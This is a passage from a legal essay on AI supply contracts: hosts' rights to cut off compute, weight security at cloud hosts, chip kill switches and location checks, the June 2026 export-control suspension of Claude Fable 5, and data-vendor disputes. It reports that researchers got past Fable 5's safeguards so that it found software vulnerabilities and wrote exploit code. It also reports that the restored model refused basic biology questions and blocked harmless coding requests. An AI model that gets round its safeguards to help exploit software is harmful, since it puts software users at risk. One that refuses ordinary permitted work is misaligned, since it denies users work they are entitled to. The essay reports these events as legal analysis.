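A clause of this kind has a sensible purpose. If a developer lost control of a model, or refused to stop a dangerous one, the company that runs the machines would be one of the few able to switch it off. It is hard to word the clause so that the host can use it in that emergency but not for commercial advantage.

The effect of a safety clause depends mostly on who judges whether there is harm. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if "we determine" that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party, so Amazon's own assessment is enough to trigger the right. The same wording in a clause about "harm to humanity" would give SpaceX very wide discretion. In February, Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil" because he thought it was biased against certain groups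 (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). Anthropic would call that a disagreement about a chatbot's answers, but a broad clause could let SpaceX treat the alleged bias as harm.

SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, and Musk has said openly that he might want the chips back for other reasons. Gene Munster, an investment manager, told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years, and that the risk was Musk changing his mind. Munster thought the provision's wording mattered less than "who's running the provision".

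The host would also have trouble finding evidence. It can measure electricity use and network traffic, but it should not be able to read the prompts that hospitals or banks send to Claude. If SpaceX could inspect those prompts to look for harm, Anthropic might break its confidentiality promises. An independent evaluator could examine the model and report only whether it had found one of the dangers listed in the contract. Those dangers should be specific, such as the model attacking outside computers or a regulator ordering the developer to withdraw it.

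The notice period should depend on the danger. An attack in progress justifies cutting off the machines involved immediately. For a suspected weakness in Claude's safeguards, SpaceX could send its evidence, give Anthropic five days to respond, and then suspend only the model in question. Anthropic would have reason to insist on such terms, because SpaceX's xAI retired several Grok models that same month after giving developers less than two weeks' warning.

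American courts usually ask whether a party used its discretion under a contract honestly and rationally, so a court would probably not decide for itself whether Claude harms humanity. In *Dalton v Educational Testing Service* (1995), a testing company refused to release a student's score because it suspected that someone else had sat the exam. Its contract let it cancel any score it found reason to doubt. New York's highest court held that the company had broken the contract by failing to consider the student's evidence in good faith. The court ordered the company to do so, but did not order it to release the score.

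If a court took the same approach to SpaceX, Anthropic could win the case and still wait a long time for its chips. It could ask for an injunction to keep the service running in the meantime, but it would have to show that it was likely to win and that money would not repair the harm. English judges also require a party to use its discretion under a contract rationally, following *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). A clause that requires "reasonable grounds" would let a judge in either country examine the evidence more closely.

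Damages would be smaller than the $120.5 billion headline figure. If SpaceX had reclaimed all the computing power in early December 2026 without the right to do so, and substitutes cost a fifth more, Anthropic would pay about $0.6 billion extra a month at the full rate. But SpaceX could lawfully have ended the contract by the end of May, so the claim for extra costs would stop there, at less than $4 billion. Anthropic would also want to claim lost sales, but supply contracts commonly exclude them.

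Anthropic's customers would be worse off. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the software company with the hospital tool could lose access to Claude without compensation because of a dispute over whether another user's Claude had harmed humanity.

### When the host refuses what the developer's safety policy requires

Less attention has gone to the opposite case, where a developer has promised to protect its models to a certain standard but the company that owns the machines refuses to help.

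Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. The May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since rewritten, required strong protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. It also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ.

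That put the duty on Anthropic alone. Yet a host's administrators control the machines that hold the weights, and its guards control the building. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that a model is therefore no more secure than its host, and that Anthropic was probably not protecting its weights against staff at the large cloud companies. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that the company applied its standard in every environment and had made no exception for cloud providers, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. His reply may well be right, but outsiders have no contract to check it against.

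California law adds legal risk to the reputational risk. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and a host's refusal to cooperate would not obviously excuse the developer.

Suppose Anthropic wants SpaceX to require two people's approval for any access to machines that hold Claude's weights, log each visit, and give Anthropic the right to send an inspector. SpaceX agrees only to the log. If SpaceX has already promised all three in the contract, Anthropic can claim breach, but like the charterers of the *Hong Kong Fir*, it can end the contract immediately only if the breach is serious enough. A missed log entry is not serious enough, but refusing all inspections for months might be,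 particularly if the contract states that Anthropic cannot lawfully keep its models there without them.

If the contract does not mention these measures, Anthropic has no claim at all. A published safety policy binds the company that published it, and a supplier that has read it has not agreed to it. Anthropic would then have to manage the risk itself:

- It could keep its most dangerous models elsewhere and use the Colossus chips for older ones, or for research that does not need the full weights.
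- It could use confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the model only inside a protected area that the host's administrators cannot read. This reduces how far Anthropic has to trust SpaceX, although a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might still get in.
- It could give 90 days' notice as soon as the agreements allow.

Anthropic has made it easier to switch suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has built software that distributes its work among different chips at different cloud companies, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Anthropic also plans to lease chips in data centres that partners run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that in July it agreed with the chipmaker AMD on up to two gigawatts of capacity, the first half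 of which should arrive in early 2027. Even with these arrangements, Anthropic could not replace Colossus in a week.

Leaving SpaceX would also be cheap compared with leaving Anthropic's other hosts. Ninety days at SpaceX's full rate cost about $9.3 billion. Anthropic has committed to pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Google rejected a security measure that its contract did not require, Anthropic could move its models but would still owe Google the money.

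The short notice period in the SpaceX agreements therefore lets SpaceX end them quickly, but it also benefits safety by letting Anthropic leave a host that will not meet its security standard. A long commitment provides the same protection only if it includes a specific exit, such as a right to terminate without further payment if the host refuses a security measure on an agreed list. Anthropic has some leverage to negotiate such a right, because the large cloud companies are its investors and customers as well as its suppliers. But Anthropic also warned investors that these companies compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs".

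### Nvidia's refusal to build in a kill switch

SpaceX depends on Nvidia, which makes the chips in Colossus. In 2025 some American politicians wanted Nvidia to build controls into its chips to discourage smuggling to China, where export rules restrict sales. People often confused location checks, which show where a chip is, with kill switches, which let somebody disable it remotely.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, contained such features. Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because a hidden control would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s device meant to give the American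 government access to encrypted phone calls, in which researchers found flaws. Reber accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe function.

His security argument is strong against a kill switch, because one stolen key could shut down hospitals' and banks' systems at once. It is weaker against location checks, which need not give anyone control over the chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject both, since Chinese buyers would avoid a chip that reported to Washington.

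A location check can be fairly simple. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or roughly 1,000 if the signal travels through optical fibre. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and it cannot locate a chip that its owner keeps offline.

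By December 2025 Nvidia had built something similar. Reuters reported that the software estimated a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and would be available first on Blackwell chips, the newest generation, whose security features suited it best. Nvidia said customers could choose to install the tool to monitor their chips, and repeated that the hardware contained no tracking technology or kill switch. The tool helps honest data centres prove where their chips are, but because it is voluntary, smugglers will not install it.

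The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of enactment. It would also require exporters to report diverted chips. Members of both parties sponsored a House version, but Congress ended 2025 without passing either bill. Neither bill as introduced required a kill switch, although the Commerce Department would have had to study further security mechanisms.

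### A cloud owner that owes a check it cannot get

A cloud company may have to verify where its chips are before any law requires it. A customer, or a lender that has accepted the chips as security for a loan, might demand location checks, or the government might make them a condition of an export licence. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia promises its lender a monthly report, certified by Nvidia, on the location of 10,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's location software does not support the chips' generation, and Nvidia declines to adapt it.

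Like Dunbar, the molasses dealer, the cloud company promised something that only another company could supply, without first getting that company's promise. It knew, or could easily have found out, which chips the software supported, so impracticability is a weak excuse. It probably has no claim against Nvidia either. The implied warranty of fitness for ordinary use does not help, because a chip without location software still performs its calculations. The Uniform Commercial Code also implies a warranty of fitness for a buyer's particular purpose if the seller knows of the purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's skill. The cloud company could use this rule if it had told Nvidia about the lender's requirement before buying, unless the sale contract disclaimed the warranty, as most do.

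Whether the company needs Nvidia's help depends on the wording of its promise. If it promised only to prove where its chips are, it can manage without Nvidia. It owns the building, and it can record serial numbers, seal the racks, admit an inspector and time the chips' replies itself. If it promised a check that the chipmaker certifies, its own evidence is a substitute, and under the reasoning in *RTI v MUR Shipping* a lender with a clearly worded right need not accept a substitute. The lender might reasonably prefer the chipmaker's certificate, because the company being checked should not run the check.

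If a new law barred the company from renting out chips without a certified check, the company could argue to its customers that a government rule had made performance impracticable. The argument would be stronger for contracts signed before May 2025, when the bill became public, because a court could treat the risk as foreseeable in later ones. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only release the company from its contracts, and the company would still have to comply with the law, perhaps by switching the chips off.

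A buyer can prevent most of this when it orders the chips. It can require the chipmaker to supply any location check the law demands during the chips' expected life, or to take back the chips it cannot update and refund part of the price. Few buyers have the bargaining power to get that from Nvidia while chips are scarce. Other buyers can promise only checks they can run themselves, and tell their customers in advance that the software may report the chips' location, since some foreign customers may have their own rules against it.

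## When a government order stops supply: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025

A government order can stop a supplier that is willing to perform. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In April 2025 Nvidia had lost the right to ship its H20 chip to China without a licence. Contract law generally excuses a supplier that obeys such an order, but only from obligations the order prevents it from meeting, and the order to Anthropic did not cover American users.

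### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that look for security flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

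Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5.

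The letter imposed a licence requirement rather than a flat ban. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence, "until further notice", before exporting the models anywhere or releasing them to any "foreign person". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and companies incorporated elsewhere. The requirement applied to foreign nationals working in America, including Anthropic's own staff.

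Lutnick said the reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not present evidence for this risk.

Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it argued that a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It later reported that, in its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), thought this defence fitted poorly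 with Anthropic's marketing, which had presented the model as exceptionally dangerous.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations without a licence, after Anthropic committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

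By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help writing a voluntary industry standard.

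### The companies that resold the model

Many customers reached Fable 5 through other companies, such as Amazon, which sells access to it through Bedrock, its service for running other developers' models. On the evening of 12 June, Amazon told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub suspended the model throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day (GitHub, 2026). Older Claude models kept working on both services and on gateways that route requests to several developers' models, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

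Fable 5 was available again on Amazon Bedrock on 1 July (Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026)) and on Copilot the same day. Google's and Microsoft's clouds restored it soon after.

A reseller such as Amazon has a less direct excuse than Anthropic, because Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Amazon told its customers that it was cutting off access at Anthropic's request. Unless the export rules also bound the reseller, it was a seller whose source had failed, like the molasses dealer Dunbar. To be excused, it would then need a clause that covers a supplier's withdrawal, or a contract under which Fable 5 was the agreed source.

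The damage was probably small, because the model had been on sale for only three days. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk* expected little immediate effect on legal software, since most vendors used more widely available models. The shutdown would not have affected the hospital's software company, which needs ten weeks to test a new model, so doctors would still have been using the old one on 12 June. Integrators whose products switch to the newest model automatically were the most exposed, a risk that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out.

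One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government rather than Anthropic. The American company, which has employees in Canada, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned.

### Why an order excuses even if it is invalid

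Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code treats government action separately from other unexpected events, excusing a seller whose performance has become impracticable because it complied in good faith with a domestic or foreign government order, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". For services, section 264 of the Restatement has much the same effect. It treats the order as an event that both sides had assumed would not happen, so the supplier does not have to prove that assumption.

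This helps a supplier a great deal when the order is legally doubtful, as the order to Anthropic was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review adds that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, training its own model on a large number of those answers.

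A supplier that waited for a court to settle this would risk heavy penalties. The Code therefore requires only that it comply in good faith. Under official comment 10 to section 2-615, the best evidence of good faith is that other businesses accept the order as binding, and both Amazon and GitHub acted immediately. Anthropic's public disagreement should not count against the company, because it disputed the reasons for the order but still called the order a "legal directive".

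Comment 10 also denies the excuse to a party that causes the government's action or colludes in it. A customer could argue that Anthropic provoked the order by refusing to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. I doubt this argument would succeed, because a voluntary withdrawal would have cut off the same customers with a weaker excuse. Anthropic had also let the government test the safeguards for weeks before the launch.

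Amazon's position is more unusual, since its own researchers' report led to the order that cut off its cloud customers. But reporting a security flaw is different from asking for a ban, and companies would be less likely to report flaws if doing so meant losing their legal excuse for not supplying customers.

English law also releases a party when performance becomes illegal, but it is stricter about foreign orders. Under *Ralli Brothers v Compañía Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), a foreign prohibition generally matters only if it applies where the contract must be performed. If the software company serves a London hospital under an English contract, the American order does not make it illegal to summarise notes in London with a different model. The company has lost a supplier, which puts it in roughly the position of the cement seller in *CTI v Transclear*.

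The same shutdown can therefore be excused under one contract and breach another. Anthropic's standard terms apply Irish law to British and EU customers and Californian law to most others. Quinn Emanuel warns parties to AI data centre projects not to assume that relief under one agreement will be available under another with a different governing law.

### Did the order stop supply to Americans?

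An American company whose staff are all American could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic cut off such companies too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

That explanation is convincing for the night of 12 June. Anthropic sees an account or an API key but not the user's nationality, and one customer's key may serve thousands of users. The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if the exporter did not know it was breaking the rules. If Anthropic had left the service running and tried to filter out foreigners, it would almost certainly have broken the order within minutes.

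American courts have excused suppliers that went further than an order required. In the 1980s US customs officers detained radios that the Harris Corporation was shipping to Iran, and after negotiations Harris agreed to stop all sales there. Its distributor sued, arguing that Harris had withdrawn voluntarily. In *Harriscom Svenska v Harris* (1993), a federal appeals court excused Harris because the government had made clear that it would otherwise use its powers to stop the sales. Anthropic could point to similar pressure, because officials had pressed it that day to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. But the letter they then sent restricted only foreign nationals, and Anthropic cited compliance with that letter, not the earlier demand, as its reason for the full shutdown.

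The excuse weakens with time. Checking every user in real time may be impossible, but a hospital already holds immigration records for its employees, and a defence contractor screens its staff under other export rules. Anthropic could have asked such customers to certify that only Americans would use the model, and reopened their accounts within a week or so. A court might ask why it did not. Anthropic could answer that it would remain liable if a certificate was wrong, that most customers could not vouch for their own users, and that it had good reason to focus on getting the order lifted. The last answer is the strongest, because the controls ended after eighteen days. If they had lasted six months, I think Anthropic would have needed to let customers certify their users.

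Section 1511 of California's Civil Code supports this approach. It excuses a party prevented from performing by "operation of law", but only to the extent that the law prevents performance. Best Lawyers similarly notes that force majeure clauses may not excuse a complete shutdown if the party could still perform in part. An English court could apply the reasoning of the barge case, in which the carrier lost because it had another vessel and chose not to use it. Anthropic would reply that it had no such alternative, because it had no working way to serve only Americans.

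### What Anthropic's terms allow

For customers on standard terms, the answer makes little financial difference, because Anthropic excludes liability for suspensions. Anthropic may suspend "any portion or all" of its services if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing them "to Customer". An American company with only American users could argue that no law prohibited Anthropic from supplying it. But Anthropic may also suspend services because of a risk to them, and a reported jailbreak is arguably such a risk. It may also suspend them if complying with the law would materially raise its costs, as checking every user's nationality probably would.

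ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* shows that the suspension clause was already in Anthropic's terms on 11 May, a month before the order, and that 263 of the 352 platforms it tracks have a similar one. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore service as soon as reasonably possible after the cause ends. A separate clause lets it terminate immediately, without the usual thirty days' notice, if it reasonably believes supplying the customer is illegal.

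The one-sentence force majeure clause protects either party "to the extent caused by circumstances beyond its reasonable control", so the question is again whether the order or Anthropic's own choice stopped supply to Americans. Even if a customer won this point, the contract would still exclude the cost of a substitute and cap damages.

A large customer might have a claim if its negotiated contract guaranteed a level of service and allowed suspension only on narrower grounds. Whether Anthropic owed it anything would then depend on how the dispute over who could lawfully use the model was resolved.

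### When the obstacle is temporary

Under section 269 of the Restatement, a temporary obstacle suspends a duty without ending it. The supplier must resume when the obstacle goes away, unless the delay has made performance materially more burdensome. In *Autry v Republic Productions* (1947), the film actor Gene Autry had joined the army while he still owed a studio several films. The California Supreme Court released him from making them after the war, because doing so would have been substantially more burdensome than before.

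The nineteen-day suspension did not change Anthropic's costs in that way, so its duty to customers would have resumed on 1 July. But a customer can't know in advance how long a suspension will last. The letter said "until further notice", and devtake quotes a changelog whose writers did not know "if or when" the model would be back. For goods, the buyer's right under section 2-616 to end the affected part of the contract also covers a material or indefinite delay, so the buyer does not have to wait to find out how long the delay will last.

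English law has less room for suspension, because frustration ends a contract. In *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick, Kerr* (1918), the Ministry of Munitions ordered a contractor to stop building a reservoir during the First World War. The House of Lords held that this ended the contract, even though a clause allowed extra time for delays. In *National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981), a local authority closed the only street leading to a warehouse for about twenty months of a ten-year lease, and the tenant still had to pay rent. A nineteen-day interruption of a one-year software contract is much closer to the street closure, so an English supplier needs a clause that suspends its duties.

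Judges consider how long the interruption seemed likely to last as well as how long it lasted. In *Embiricos v Sydney Reid* (1914), war between Greece and Turkey had made it unsafe for a Greek ship to pass through the Dardanelles, and the charterers gave up the voyage. Turkey then unexpectedly opened the strait for a time, but the charterers had been entitled to act on what was probable when they gave up the voyage. A customer that left Anthropic in the first week could make the same argument, but it would have to show that a long interruption was likely and that it had paid for Fable 5 specifically, not just for some Claude model.

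### Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the performance limits that the United States set in October 2023 for chips sold to China. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government allowed no grace period for chips Nvidia had already made.

Nvidia first warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. It eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter before the order and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

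Much of this loss came from orders customers had already placed. Reuters reported in April 2025, citing one source, that Nvidia had taken about $18 billion of H20 orders since January, and that some large Chinese customers had received no warning. Nvidia has not published the contracts or said how it settled them. If the UN sales convention governed a direct sale, Article 79 could protect Nvidia from damages, but a buyer that ended the contract could still recover any deposit.

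The buyers could have argued that Nvidia had accepted the risk of new restrictions. The government had restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022 and the versions it redesigned to comply in 2023. By 2025 a third round was an obvious possibility, and under comment 10, government interference does not excuse a seller who has accepted that risk. Nvidia could have replied that the H20 was lawful when it accepted the orders. The buyers' argument would be harder to use against Anthropic, because Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

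Nvidia was also a buyer, and part of the $4.5 billion was for commitments to its own suppliers. The order stopped Nvidia from exporting finished chips to China but did not stop anyone from selling it the parts. Nvidia had lost its reason for buying them, which excuses a buyer only if the contract has lost its whole purpose. Nvidia could still use some parts elsewhere, and it later sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China.

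### Licence rules and outright bans

If a government bans a sale outright, the seller can only comply. If it requires a licence, the seller usually has to try to get one before it can claim an excuse for not delivering, and may have to accept some cost. In the English case *Brauer v James Clark* (1952), a seller of Brazilian fibre could obtain an export licence only if it paid its own suppliers 20 to 30 per cent more. The Court of Appeal held that it should have paid. Lord Justice Denning suggested that the answer would have been different if the price had been a hundred times higher.

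Nvidia faced a similar question in August 2025, when the government began to grant H20 licences and officials said they expected 15% of the revenue in return. Under the reasoning in *Brauer*, a seller with a binding contract would probably have to accept a charge of that size, if the charge was lawful. No regulation had set the charge, so Nvidia could have objected that the government had no right to the money.

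The licences did not restore H20 sales. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. So an American licence can remove the seller's excuse for not delivering, but a buyer whose own government has told it not to take delivery may then need an excuse for refusing the chips.

Anthropic obtained its release differently, by changing the product. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model also refused basic questions about biology. A supplier that must make reasonable efforts to obtain a licence might have to accept changes like these, but a customer that had bought the June version could argue that it had not got the same product back. Under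 section 269, the original contractual duty resumes.

For the hospital's software company, the return of a suspended model can be riskier than its loss. If the order had come a year later, after the company had tested Fable 5 and put it into use, the model that returned on 1 July might have refused to summarise a note about a dangerous infection, or passed the note to Opus 4.8 without the hospital's approval. The company's duty to test every new version would have applied again, and the company could have breached it by restarting too quickly.

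The hospital's contract should therefore say that a suspended model may return to use only after it has been tested again. Terms.Law's *The AI vendor shutdown problem*, a commentary by a Californian lawyer, suggests using the nineteen days of June to decide how long an interruption must last before the customer may end the contract, "whatever the cause". The software company should keep a list of which doctors count as foreign nationals under export rules, so that it can offer its supplier a certificate on the first day of the next order.

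## Data suppliers that will not disclose, delete or continue

When a contract for chips or model access ends, the customer can no longer use them. Ending a data contract stops future deliveries, but it does not remove the effects of earlier data from a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the data, and those weights stay the same even if the developer deletes every file the vendor sent.

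A supplier can immediately cut off data that a model looks up while answering. Suppose a data vendor sells the hospital's software company a set of 40,000 patients' notes, with the names removed, which the company uses to fine-tune (further train) a model. The vendor also sells it access to a database of drug interactions, which the company's summary tool consults for every patient. If the vendor closes the account, the fine-tuned model works as before, but the tool loses the database. The tool may then base its drug warnings on what the model learned in training, and a doctor might not notice. The company should make the tool stop issuing these warnings whenever the database does not respond.

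The buyer also has less bargaining power once training begins. Before then, it can reject a batch of notes and refuse to pay, but rejecting notes it has already trained on achieves little. A contract should therefore require the vendor to deliver its safety paperwork before the buyer has to accept the data.

### Proof of origin and consent

The buyer needs to know where the data came from and whether the people in it agreed to its use in AI training. When a regular dealer sells goods, section 2-312 of the Uniform Commercial Code implies a warranty that nobody else has a rightful infringement claim. A data licence may not count as a sale of goods, so the buyer should ask for an express warranty that the vendor had the right to collect and license the data, and that any consent covers AI training. The buyer should also ask to see the records of collection and consent, because a warranty only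 provides a claim for money after something has gone wrong.

If the vendor refuses to show its records, the buyer can test a random sample. If the sample contains no bad records, the highest plausible share of bad records in the whole set, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the sample size. For example, if a random sample of 300 notes contains no patient names, up to 1% of the full set, or 400 of 40,000 notes, might still contain one. The buyer could then run a filter over all the notes to remove names.

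Neither method helps determine whether patients consented, because a note looks the same either way. Without the records, the company can only drop the source and collect notes itself from hospitals that can show their permissions.

Buying data through a middleman does not remove the legal risk. Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, accusing SerpApi of scraping Reddit's content to sell to Perplexity. In July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan declined to dismiss most of the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

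### Screening for illegal images

A developer can do more of this work alone. Child-protection organisations maintain digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and software can match the images in a dataset against them. This misses new images, so developers add classifiers that estimate how likely an image is to be illegal. A developer of an image model can also leave out all sexual material, which removes many of the images that matching misses, along with a good deal of lawful content.

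Staff cannot simply open a sample to check for child sexual abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. The vendor should screen the files before sending them. Screening matters even for datasets that many developers already use. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. If a vendor will not screen its images or explain how it does so, refusing the delivery is safer than filtering it afterwards.

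### Deletion after training

A person may ask a company to delete their data months after a developer has trained a model on it. The developer can easily delete the record from its files. Retraining without the record reliably removes its influence on the model, but is expensive. Machine unlearning is a cheaper method that adjusts the existing weights to make the model behave as if it had never seen the record, but researchers have sometimes recovered supposedly unlearned material with a little further training. Filtering the model's answers is cheaper still, but leaves the weights unchanged.

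All of this is harder if the vendor will not identify the records. Suppose the software company paid $200,000 for its 40,000 notes, then learns that a clinic supplied 6,000 of them without permission. Repeating the fine-tuning costs $50,000, and retesting and reapproving the product costs $500,000. If the vendor identifies the 6,000 notes, the company loses $550,000. If the vendor refuses, the company has to discard all 40,000 and buy replacements for another $200,000, so it loses $750,000. If liability is capped at the fees paid, the company can recover at most $200,000 in either case.

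It is also unclear whether a promise to "delete all copies" covers the model. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained reproductions of them. Both were copyright rulings. A contract can avoid the question by stating whether the buyer must retrain the model and who pays. Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

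Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco on 4 June 2025, partly over the deletion of users' posts. Reddit licenses these posts to Google and OpenAI but not to Anthropic, and claims that Anthropic scraped them anyway to train Claude, in breach of Reddit's user agreement. It also claims that Anthropic interfered with Reddit's contracts with its users. Mondaq's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* says those contracts oblige Reddit to protect users' privacy. Reddit may struggle to do so if another company keeps posts that users have deleted.

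Anthropic moved Reddit's content-scraping suit to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copyright. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court (Mondaq, *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not*, 2026). In September a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's bid to dismiss it (Berg, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*, 2026).

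According to the National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), Reddit's claims for breach of contract, interference and unfair competition can proceed, and Reddit may rewrite two others. The judge allowed the interference claim partly because Claude had answered that it did not know whether Anthropic had deleted the Reddit data. That is weak evidence, since a model normally has no access to its developer's deletion records. But Reddit only had to make adequate allegations at this stage, and no court has yet decided whether Anthropic is liable or must delete anything.

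### Scale AI's customers leave

Some data vendors hire raters to write example answers, grade a model's attempts or label documents. These vendors must know what the developer wants to improve, so they also hold the developer's secrets.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest of these vendors, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reported on 14 June that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, intended to stop working with it. Five days later *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was also leaving, although its finance chief had just signalled that it would keep using Scale. Scale had done only a small fraction of OpenAI's data work.

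Scale AI's customers feared that Meta would learn their research plans. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI denied leaving for this reason. It also reports that Scale had left confidential training materials for Google, xAI and Meta in Google Docs that outsiders could open and, in some cases, edit. Customers therefore had a security reason to leave, apart from Meta's investment.

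An ordinary change-of-control clause might not have helped them, because 49% is less than a majority. A customer that paid for each task could stop ordering, but one that had promised a minimum spend might have owed the rest. A better clause would let the customer leave without charge if a competitor buys, say, a tenth of the vendor or hires its chief executive. It should also require the vendor to return or delete the customer's instructions. The vendor's staff will still remember what they learned, so their duty of confidentiality has to continue after the contract ends.

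Scale AI's customers could turn to other suppliers. The chief executive of Handshake, a rival vendor, said demand had tripled overnight, according to Greenbot's *Google ditches Scale AI over Meta ‘espionage’ fears*, which relayed Reuters' reporting. Scale cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025. In December 2026 it cut dozens more jobs in the team that serves the leading AI developers, but Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that the company's revenue should still pass $1 billion for the year.

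### Mercor's security breach

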